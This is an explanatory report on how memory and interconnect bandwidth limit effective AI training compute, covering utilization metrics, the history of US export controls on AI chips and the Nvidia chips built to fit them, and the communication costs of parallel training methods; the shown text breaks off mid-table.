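# Interconnect and memory-bandwidth limits and the gap between nominal and effective training compute

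## Nominal, achieved and effective compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and use it to compare models, forecast progress and estimate what a company or country could build with the chips it owns. Several governments also impose requirements on models trained above a compute threshold, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends.

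Many compute estimates start from a chip's advertised speed. A chip reaches that speed only when data arrives fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, so a training run carries out fewer useful operations than the advertised figure implies. The gap depends partly on the speed of the chip's memory and its links to other chips, which the advertised figure leaves out.

### What a training run does

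A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in matrices. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the chips multiply a batch of tokens through the matrices, layer by layer, to predict each next token. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would change the prediction error. An update rule called the optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Each step starts from the weights produced by the last one, so in ordinary training no chip can get far ahead of the others.

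*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models a network as a stack of matrix multiplications, so the arithmetic per token follows almost directly from the number of weights. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications of the same size for each one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the inputs. This adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per weight per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only the weights used for that token (the active parameters) count.

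Training a large language model takes more compute and memory than a single chip can provide. Patel and Singh (2026) estimate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One chip performing 10^15 operations per second continuously would need 200 years. The model also wouldn't fit in one chip's memory. Its weights alone take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, while Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80, and training must also store gradients and optimizer state. Developers therefore split the work across many chips, and according to Epoch AI, frontier projects now require tens to hundreds of thousands of them. The chips must exchange intermediate results and gradients throughout the run.

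### Three attributes of a chip

**Peak arithmetic** is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip could perform if its arithmetic units were never idle. A peak figure is meaningful only with a stated precision, the number of bits used for each number, because halving the precision roughly doubles the rate. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 16-bit peaks of 312 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100.

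**Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its attached memory. AI chips usually use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked and packaged beside the processor. The rate is 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100, 4.8 on the H200 and 8 on the B200, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specification pages from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

The roofline model, a standard formula, connects these first two attributes. As Patel and Singh describe it, a chip's attainable speed is either its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth times the operations the program performs per byte moved, whichever is smaller. Dividing the H100's peak rate by its bandwidth gives about 295 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte is limited by memory bandwidth and leaves part of the arithmetic capacity idle. Large matrix multiplications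 can exceed this ratio because they reuse each number many times, but simpler element-by-element operations do not.

**Interconnect bandwidth** is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it is much higher over short distances than long ones. Inside a server, Nvidia chips communicate over fast links called NVLink. Between servers, data crosses a slower network through a network card. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 900 gigabytes per second as the unrestricted NVLink rate for the H100 generation. That figure adds both directions together, so an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second while receiving 450. A 400-gigabit network card carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, a ninth as much. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, NVLink extends across a rack of 72 chips, at 900 gigabytes per second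 in each direction. The literature uses both one-way and two-way figures, and confusing them produces an error of a factor of two.

Peak arithmetic has grown much faster than memory or interconnect bandwidth. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the peak arithmetic of server hardware rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. William Wulf and Sally McKee had anticipated the problem in 1995, when they coined the phrase "memory wall".

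A newer and more uniform dataset confirms that memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia datacenter chips released through 2025. Peak 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth every 3.41 years. Among the best chips of each year, arithmetic grew 68.7% a year and bandwidth 29.6%. They fitted no trend for interconnect, so Gholami and colleagues' figure remains the long-run estimate for interconnect growth.

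Much of this divergence comes from specialization. Hardware support for 16-bit numbers, followed in 2017 by units dedicated to matrix multiplication, raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Among the top chips, the ratio of arithmetic performance to memory bandwidth grew 30.2% a year for 16-bit arithmetic but only 7.3% for 64-bit, which matters to scientific computing and hardly at all to AI. The measured divergence also depends on the years chosen. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that Nvidia's 64-bit performance rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, but 64-bit performance peaked in 2022.

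The gap has not always widened. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about 2.3 times the H100's peak 16-bit throughput (2,250 trillion FLOP/s on the B300) and about 2.4 times its memory bandwidth (on the B200). In late 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips.

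### Utilization

Engineers summarize all the waiting in one percentage, model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Chowdhery and colleagues introduced in 2022 in their paper on Google's PaLM model. It is the share of peak arithmetic that goes into operations the model's mathematics requires:

MFU = (tokens per second × model FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

MFU differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays. The software can show a chip as busy while it waits on memory and its MFU falls, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026). MFU also excludes work that a chip does only because memory is limited. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. Doing this throughout the model adds 30–40% to computing time, according to *Reducing Activation Recomputation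 in Large Transformer Models* (2022). A related measure, hardware FLOP utilization, includes the repeated operations. With a more selective method, a trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s reached 57.0% hardware FLOP utilization and 56.3% MFU.

Papers differ in what they count in the numerator, mainly in how they treat attention, the part of the model in which each token draws on others in the same text. The compute attention needs grows with the length of the text, so a count of 6 FLOP per parameter misses it. The PaLM formula therefore adds a second term of 12 × layers × attention heads per layer × head size × sequence length for each token. This term counts every pair of tokens, but language models are causal, meaning that each token draws only on earlier ones, so about half the pairs contribute nothing. Efficient software skips those pairs, and the causal convention leaves them out of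 the count, which halves the term.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the full count in their 2022 Chinchilla paper, which shaped how developers balance model size against data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the conventions and adopts the causal count as closer to best practice. The choice can change MFU noticeably. For the same run of DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues report 43.73% with the full count and 38.94% with the causal count. The difference is largest for small models and long texts. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention makes up 18.8% of the operations in a half-billion-parameter model reading 4,096 tokens at a time, even on the causal count. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention's share is about 2%, partly because tokens cannot attend across document boundaries, and the MFU figures exclude it.

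The choice of denominator also matters. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) explicitly reports runs that use 4-bit arithmetic as a percentage of the 16-bit peak. This figure is a good measure of training speed, but it does not show how fully the 4-bit units were used. Because the 4-bit peak is about four times the 16-bit peak, it could in principle exceed 100%.

The percentage also depends on the time window. The Beam run averaged 21% in steady operation, but 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. Multiplying a steady-state percentage by the whole length of a run therefore overstates the work done.

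### From nominal to effective compute

Three quantities follow from this, each derived from the one before.

*Nominal compute* is the number of chips times peak FLOP/s, at a stated precision, times running time. *Achieved compute* is nominal compute times utilization: the model operations the chips actually carried out. *Effective compute* adjusts achieved compute for how much the model learns from each operation, relative to a stated reference recipe. In one line:

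effective compute = nominal compute × utilization × learning per operation

The last factor is the hardest to determine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if a new training method needs only a tenth of the compute to match the old one's performance. The paper found that the gain depends on the performance level at which it is measured. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at a modest performance level and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Most of the smaller refinements tested gave less than a factor of two each, and their combined gain was less than the product of the individual gains. A multiplier of this kind therefore needs a named reference method and a stated scale.

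Some sources define "effective compute" as training compute adjusted only for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies training compute by the gain in compute efficiency, and Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* converts "physical FLOP" into "effective FLOP" in the same way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) likewise uses a single algorithmic multiplier. This definition suits long-range forecasts, in which better methods and data may cut the compute needed for a given result several-fold each year, though published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It is less suited to questions about hardware because it does not account for utilization separately. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) addresses a similar concern by separating "logical compute", the model-side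 work, from the time, power and hardware needed to deliver it.

There are two ways to estimate a run's achieved compute. The hardware count multiplies the number of chips by peak FLOP/s per chip, time and utilization. The model count multiplies 6 by the active parameters and the training tokens. An outsider who knows only how many chips a developer used has to guess the utilization to use the hardware count. The model count requires no information about the hardware.

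The factor of 6 is a decent approximation. Zhao and colleagues give 2,448 billion FLOP per token for a dense model with 405 billion parameters, while multiplying the parameter count by 6 gives 2,430 billion. For a 72-billion-parameter model they give 394 billion against a predicted 432 billion, and for DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, 250 billion against 222 billion. Errors of about 10% are normal, and they are larger for small models processing long texts.

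Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 30 days (2.59 million seconds). Its nominal compute is 2.59 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilization, its achieved compute is 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 20 billion active parameters on 8.64 trillion tokens. If the developer's training recipe is 1.5 times as compute-efficient as the reference recipe, effective compute is 1.56 × 10^24 FLOP.

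Now suppose slower links cut utilization to 30%. The developer can stop on the same day with less training done, or keep going until the model has been trained on all its data.

| | 40% utilization | 30%, same 30 days | 30%, same model and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 30 days | 30 days | 40 days |
| Nominal compute (FLOP) | 2.59 × 10^24 | 2.59 × 10^24 | 3.46 × 10^24 |
| Achieved compute (FLOP) | 1.04 × 10^24 | 0.78 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^24 |
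| Training tokens | 8.64 trillion | 6.48 trillion | 8.64 trillion |

Nominal compute does not reflect the loss in either case. It stays the same when the run does less work in the same time, and it rises when the run takes longer to do the same work.

Nvidia has sold chips much like the ones in this example. The A800 and H800, made to comply with US export rules, matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed for AI work but had slower links between chips. A developer using such chips can try to recover the lost utilization by dividing the work differently or by changing the model so that less data has to move, though a changed model may learn more or less from each operation. If a policy lowers one attribute of a chip but leaves its peak arithmetic speed alone, which of nominal, achieved and effective compute changes, and by how much?

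## What US export rules have limited and the chips built to fit them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces US export controls on AI chips. Its first rule, in October 2022, limited arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth in combination. A year later the bureau dropped the interconnect limit and relied on arithmetic alone. Since December 2024 it has also restricted memory bandwidth, first in memory sold separately and then in finished chips. Nvidia responded to several of these changes with chips for China that fell just below the new limits, usually by lowering only the controlled attribute.

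### October 2022: arithmetic and links together

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new entry on the US list of controlled goods, numbered 3A090. From October 21, 2022, a chip fell under this entry only if it met both of these conditions:

- an arithmetic score of 4,800 or more, which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation
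- a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more over all the chip's inputs and outputs, with both directions added together

Companies needed a license to send such a chip to China, and the bureau would presume denial for most applications. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) stated the thresholds more simply for exporters as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and an interconnect speed of 600 GB/s.

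A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so one with a transfer rate below 600 GB/s was not controlled, however fast its arithmetic was. The transfer rate excluded traffic to and from volatile memory, such as the chip's HBM. The entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the controlled rate, so a manufacturer could not comply by limiting a chip's transfer rate with a setting that the customer could reverse.

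Both thresholds used theoretical maximums. The bureau took the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, but ignored the higher rates some chips reach on sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. The thresholds therefore applied to the same advertised peak used to calculate nominal compute, and no part of the test measured how fast a chip trains a model.

The thresholds were just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100. Its 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits give it a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections alone carry 600 GB/s. The H100 easily exceeded both thresholds. A few weeks before the rule, Nvidia and AMD had announced that the government was requiring licenses for the A100, the H100 and two AMD chips. The government imposed this requirement through "is informed" letters, which apply to a single company and don't need a published rule.

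### How the A800 and H800 fit under 600 GB/s

Nvidia responded by removing some of the NVLink links and leaving the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth unchanged. Each link carries 50 GB/s, counting both directions. The A100 has twelve links, for a total of 600 GB/s, and the H100 has eighteen, for 900 GB/s. The A800 and H800 each have eight, for 400 GB/s.

The 600 GB/s limit covered every port on a chip, so it counted both NVLink and PCI Express, the standard link to the server's main processor and network cards. The A800 and H800 each had 400 GB/s of NVLink. PCI Express added about 64 GB/s in the A100 generation and 128 in the H100 generation, bringing the totals to about 464 GB/s for the A800 and 528 for the H800.

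Nvidia stopped at eight links on the H800, although the limit allowed nine. A ninth would have brought the chip to 578 GB/s, and a tenth would have put it over the limit at 628 GB/s. Nvidia may have chosen eight partly because eight links divide evenly among the four NVLink switch chips in an H100-generation server.

Some early press accounts gave the H800's link speed as 300 GB/s. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek, who trained the V3 model on H800s, report that its NVLink bandwidth is 400 GB/s, down from 900. Confusing one-way and two-way figures would not explain the difference, because 400 GB/s in both directions combined is 200 GB/s in each. Early reports said that Nvidia had cut the H100's transfer rate by about half, and the 300 GB/s figure more likely came from halving the A100's 600 GB/s by mistake. Half of the H100's 900 GB/s is 450, which is much closer to DeepSeek's number. The 400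 GB/s figure is the better one to use because it comes from engineers who ran the chips.

The cut affected traffic inside the server much more than traffic between servers. The H800's PCI Express connection carries about 64 GB/s each way, enough for a 400-gigabit network card at its full 50 GB/s. The bureau later confirmed that it had never meant the rule to cover telecommunications equipment such as routers and switches. An H800 cluster could therefore have the same network between servers as an H100 cluster. But the H800's NVLink was only four times as fast as one of those network cards in each direction, compared with nine times on the H100.

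### October 2023: arithmetic alone

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth from the test. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In the new rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

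The bureau did not name those chips at that point or publish any measurement of how much slower they were. Outside analysts had little doubt which ones it meant. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around interconnect speed. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, also linked the update to chips like the A800 and H800.

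When a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in the rule that it was retaining this parameter in the revised entry, but the revised entry has no such parameter. A transfer-rate test, set at 150 GB/s, remains only in a less restrictive entry for lower-performance chips, which applies to exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. The reply is probably a drafting error, since the press release and the legal text agree.

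The new rule kept the threshold of 4,800 but defined the score more carefully, because companies had complained that the term "operations" had no agreed meaning. The score is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the data sheet. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest resulting score counts.

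The H100's data sheet lists 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The 8-bit figure gives nearly the same TPP, because the chip performs twice as many operations with half as many bits. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP, more than three times the threshold. It had been legal to export only because of its slower links.

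The second new measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The rule has two tiers:

- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

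For datacenter chips in the lower tier, an exporter could notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a license. Chips not designed or marketed for datacenters were exempt below a TPP of 4,800. The rule also extended the license requirement beyond China to countries through which the bureau feared chips might reach Chinese buyers.

The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips. If a designer cut the H100's 814-square-millimeter die into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, which would put it in the upper tier. The test only makes sense if many small chips, linked together, can do the work of fewer large ones. Dropping the interconnect test rests on a similar judgment, that slower links had not done enough to prevent large training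 runs.

The rule covered the A800 and H800 at once. Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* reproduces Nvidia's filing on the affected products, which included the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The L40, L40S and RTX 4090 don't have NVLink, so the 2022 rule could not have covered them. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) reported that Intel's Gaudi2 also appeared to be banned, and interpreted the update as a warning to chip companies not to spend money on high-performance designs for China.

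A separate control on supercomputers in China is similarly based on peak arithmetic speed and physical size. It applies to systems that provide at least 100 petaflops (100 × 10^15 FLOP/s) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The bureau said in its replies to comments that such machines typically have a high-speed interconnect, but it set no minimum bandwidth.

The bureau still saw a possible use for interconnect limits. In the same document, it invited comments on exempting chips that could not work together in large numbers. Its example was a sealed product with up to 256 AI chips and fast links inside, but no more than 1 GB/s of communication with the outside in at least one direction. The chips might use cryptographic signatures to recognize the others in their set.

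If 256 chips shared that 1 GB/s equally, each would get about 4 megabytes per second, less than a ten-thousandth of the speed of a 400-gigabit network card. Such a tight limit on traffic leaving the set would seriously hinder a training run across thousands of chips. The 2022 limit of 600 GB/s per chip was far less restrictive.

### The H20: slow arithmetic, fast links

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the compromise made in the H800. Its peak is 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, about 15% of the H800's, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its die has the same area as the H100's, so its performance density is about 2.9. The first part of the lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 and the second at a performance density of 3.2, and the H20 is below both thresholds.

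Because the rules no longer limited interconnect, Nvidia restored NVLink to its full 900 GB/s in the H20. It also gave the chip about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100's 3,350 GB/s. The H20's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth is only 37 operations per byte, compared with about 295 for the H100. Its arithmetic units therefore seldom wait for memory, which makes the chip much better at generating text than one would expect from its TPP. In nominal compute, however, it takes nearly seven H20s to equal one H800.

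### December 2024 and April 2025: memory bandwidth

The first limit on memory applied to HBM sold separately from the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added it in December 2024 as entry 3A090.c. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the entry covers HBM stacks whose "memory bandwidth density", the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded this threshold.

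A stack with an area of 110 square millimeters, for example, would reach the export threshold at 220 GB/s. The H100's five stacks provide 3,350 GB/s in total, or 670 GB/s each.

An exception covers memory stacks with bandwidth below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter. A company may ship these directly to a packaging site if it has its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, has no parent company in China, and meets further conditions. For most other shipments to China, the bureau presumes denial.

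The new entry did not restrict the H20. As Covington points out, once HBM is part of a chip, the HBM parameters no longer determine the chip's classification. The control made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain memory for their own processors. For a few months, the United States restricted the HBM that a Chinese chipmaker could buy while allowing Nvidia to sell China a finished chip with more memory bandwidth than the H100.

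That ended in April 2025, again through letters to individual companies. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Press reports said the rule required a license at thresholds of 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined.

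If those figures are right, the H20 was restricted because of its memory bandwidth, which is almost three times the limit. Its NVLink and PCI Express connections total about 1,028 GB/s, which is under the input and output threshold. Press reports in August 2025 described another Nvidia chip for China, the RTX 6000D, which used conventional graphics memory instead of HBM and had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. By then the government had told Nvidia that it would license the H20 after all.

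### January 2026: a higher ceiling for arithmetic and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy for much faster chips. Since January 15, 2026, the bureau has reviewed license applications for exports from the United States to China or Macau case by case, rather than presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company cannot design a new one to fit the limits.

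The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the limits seem closely matched to the AMD chip. The MI325X's peak of about 1,307 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

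This rule does not cap interconnect bandwidth, but exporters have to report it. The definition resembles the one from 2022, adding up bandwidth in both directions over all inputs and outputs, including PCI Express. It excludes traffic between chips in the same package. This matters for newer processors such as the B200, which joins two large dies with a very fast internal connection.

All memory traffic counts under one of the two bandwidth definitions. Traffic to memory attached directly to the chip, whether HBM or ordinary graphics memory, counts as memory bandwidth, while traffic to memory reached through the chip's interconnect may count as interconnect bandwidth instead. Only memory bandwidth has a limit, so a chip could in principle stay below 6,500 GB/s by reaching part of its memory through its interconnect. Officials would see the high interconnect figure in the application and could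 refuse the license.

The rule also requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity stated in the application. In 2022 and 2023 the government relied on the manufacturer's highest advertised figure.

The rules also cap the total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau at half the total TPP of the same product sold for use in the United States. Because every unit of a product has the same TPP, this limits the number of chips that can be exported.

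The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 relied more heavily on TPP, using it to set quotas. Many countries would have had a quota of about 790 million TPP through 2027. That equals about 50,000 H100s or 50,000 H800s, because the two chips have the same TPP. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The chips side by side

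The table gives the manufacturers' peak figures for the server version of each chip, without the higher rates for sparse matrices. The interconnect column adds the bandwidth in both directions and covers only the fast links between AI chips, leaving out PCI Express and network cards. For the H800, it uses DeepSeek's figure. TPP is calculated from the 16-bit rate.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s, both directions) | TPP |
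|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2,039 | 600 | 4,992 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 2,039 | 400 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 900 | 15,824 |
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | 400 | 15,824 |
| H20 | 148 | 4,000 | 900 | 2,368 |
| H200 | 989 | 4,800 | 900 | 15,824 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 36,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 752–800 | 3,200 | 784 | 12,032–12,800 |

The H100, H800 and H200 have the same TPP, so an estimate of nominal compute is the same whichever chip is used. But the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than the other two and more than twice the H800's interconnect bandwidth.

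The Ascend 910C is listed with a range because its maker, the Chinese company Huawei, has published two figures for its peak rate. On paper, it has about four-fifths of the H800's arithmetic rate, nearly the same memory bandwidth and almost twice the interconnect bandwidth. Huawei does not need to import its own processor, so US rules affect the 910C mainly through its supply chain. Under the October 2023 rule, if a Chinese company orders a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the chip factory must treat the order as a warning sign that the chip probably needs a license. The December 2024 rule restricts the HBM itself.

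## How slower links between chips lengthen a training step

For AI training, the H800 differs from the H100 only in its slower NVLink, so it trains more slowly only to the extent that its chips wait for data sent over that link. The delay depends on how many bytes each training step sends over NVLink, which depends on how the developer divides the work among the chips.

There are four basic ways to divide the work of training among chips, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are no others. Developers can split a single matrix multiplication along the batch (data parallelism) or along the weight matrix (tensor parallelism). They can also assign different multiplications to different chips, by layer (pipeline parallelism) or by expert (expert parallelism).

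Large runs combine several of these. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) benchmarked a model with GPT-3's dimensions on 1,536 A100s. The model had 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is how many numbers represented each token between layers. Each copy of the model filled 96 chips, with the layers divided along a chain of 12 servers and each layer split across the eight chips in its server. In each step, 16 copies processed 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 96 sequences per copy. The traffic figures for this example assume 16-bit numbers and no recomputation of intermediate results.

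### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes a different part of the batch, so each computes different gradients. The chips must sum these gradients before the optimizer updates the weights.

The chips do this with an operation called an all-reduce, in which each chip starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. In the usual method, each chip first collects and adds up one portion of the list, and then the chips pass the finished portions around. With N chips, each chip sends (N − 1)/N of the list in each phase, for a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the length of the list. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this is the minimum if the chips themselves do the adding.

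For data parallelism, the list contains one gradient for every weight on the chip:

numbers sent per chip per step = 2P(d − 1)/d

P is the number of weights the chip holds and d is the number of copies of the model. In the example, each chip holds 1.82 billion weights and sends 6.8 GB per step. The copies are in different servers, so this traffic crosses the network and takes 0.14 seconds at 50 GB/s. Much of that time does not lengthen the step, because a chip can send the gradients of the later layers while it computes those of the earlier ones.

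A variant called fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by also dividing the weights among the copies. The chips gather each layer's weights shortly before using them. According to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), this method sends 1.5 times as much data as ordinary data parallelism, and the chips normally repeat the transfers for every small portion of the batch. In the 2021 benchmark on 1,536 A100s, a scheme of this type reached 44 trillion FLOP/s per chip, compared with 141 trillion for the mixed layout. Better scheduling has since made sharding more competitive. Fan and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, combined sharding with the other methods and trained a test model 1.27–1.31 times as fast as a tuned layout with pipeline parallelism.

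### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips (a stage) holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output, called activations, to the next stage. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way.

The developer cuts the batch into microbatches so that different stages can work on different ones at the same time. For a microbatch of b sequences with s tokens each, and a model of width h, the traffic is:

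numbers sent across each stage boundary per microbatch = bsh forward and bsh backward

In the example, a microbatch is one sequence, and its activations total 50 MB at each boundary they cross. All eight chips in the sending server hold the same output, so each sends one-eighth through its own network card, and the receiving chips reassemble the pieces over NVLink. The network traffic comes to 1.2 GB per chip per step.

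The main cost of a pipeline is idle time. If there are p stages, the last one waits for p − 1 forward passes before it has any work, and at the end of the step the first one waits for p − 1 backward passes. With m microbatches, the idle time is therefore:

idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1)/m

With 12 stages and 96 microbatches, that is 11/96, or 11.5%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by giving each stage several separate blocks of layers instead of one long block. Using v blocks per stage divides the idle time by v but multiplies the pipeline traffic by v. Newer "zero-bubble" schedules fill the gaps with weight-gradient calculations, which no other stage needs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that one such schedule removes the idle time completely but needs about twice the memory.

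### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies the activations by one matrix, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each chip holds some columns of the first matrix and the corresponding rows of the second. It can do all three operations without exchanging data with the others, but it ends up with only a partial sum of the output. An all-reduce then adds up the partial sums. The attention part works the same way, with each chip handling some of the attention heads.

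This requires two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each over bsh numbers. With t chips sharing the layer, the traffic is:

numbers sent per chip, per layer and microbatch = 8bsh(t − 1)/t

In the example, this adds up to 271 GB per chip per step, about 40 times the data-parallel traffic. Sending that much through a 50 GB/s network card would take 5.4 seconds, while an H100 running at its peak rate would finish the arithmetic in 2.2 seconds. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where NVLink connects the chips. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training, reports that extending tensor parallelism from one server to two typically cuts throughput by about 43%. Extending pipeline parallelism from one server to two, with few microbatches, cut it by only 14%.

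### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, developers can put different experts on different chips. A routing step chooses k experts for each token. The token's chip sends its h numbers to the chips that hold those experts, and they send back their results. The backward pass repeats both transfers with gradients:

numbers sent per token per layer = up to 4kh

The total is a little lower in practice because some tokens find an expert on their own chip. If each token uses only one expert, the result can go straight to the chip that holds the next layer's expert, without returning first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume this simpler design, which halves the traffic.

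As Fan and colleagues point out, the expert traffic per chip has a ceiling however many chips share the experts, because each token goes to at most k chips. Tensor traffic has no such ceiling, since each chip in a tensor-parallel group of t chips sends 8h(t − 1) numbers for every token in its own share of the batch. That comes to 56h for eight chips, compared with at most 32h for a model that uses eight experts per token. Expert groups can therefore be much larger than tensor groups, and often span many servers, using both NVLink and the network.

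A mixture-of-experts model also does less arithmetic per token than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so it has less computation to overlap with communication between chips. Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025) reports that communication can take nearly half the execution time in mixture-of-experts layers.

| Method | Data sent | Numbers sent per chip | Example, per step | Usual link |
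|---|---|---|---|---|
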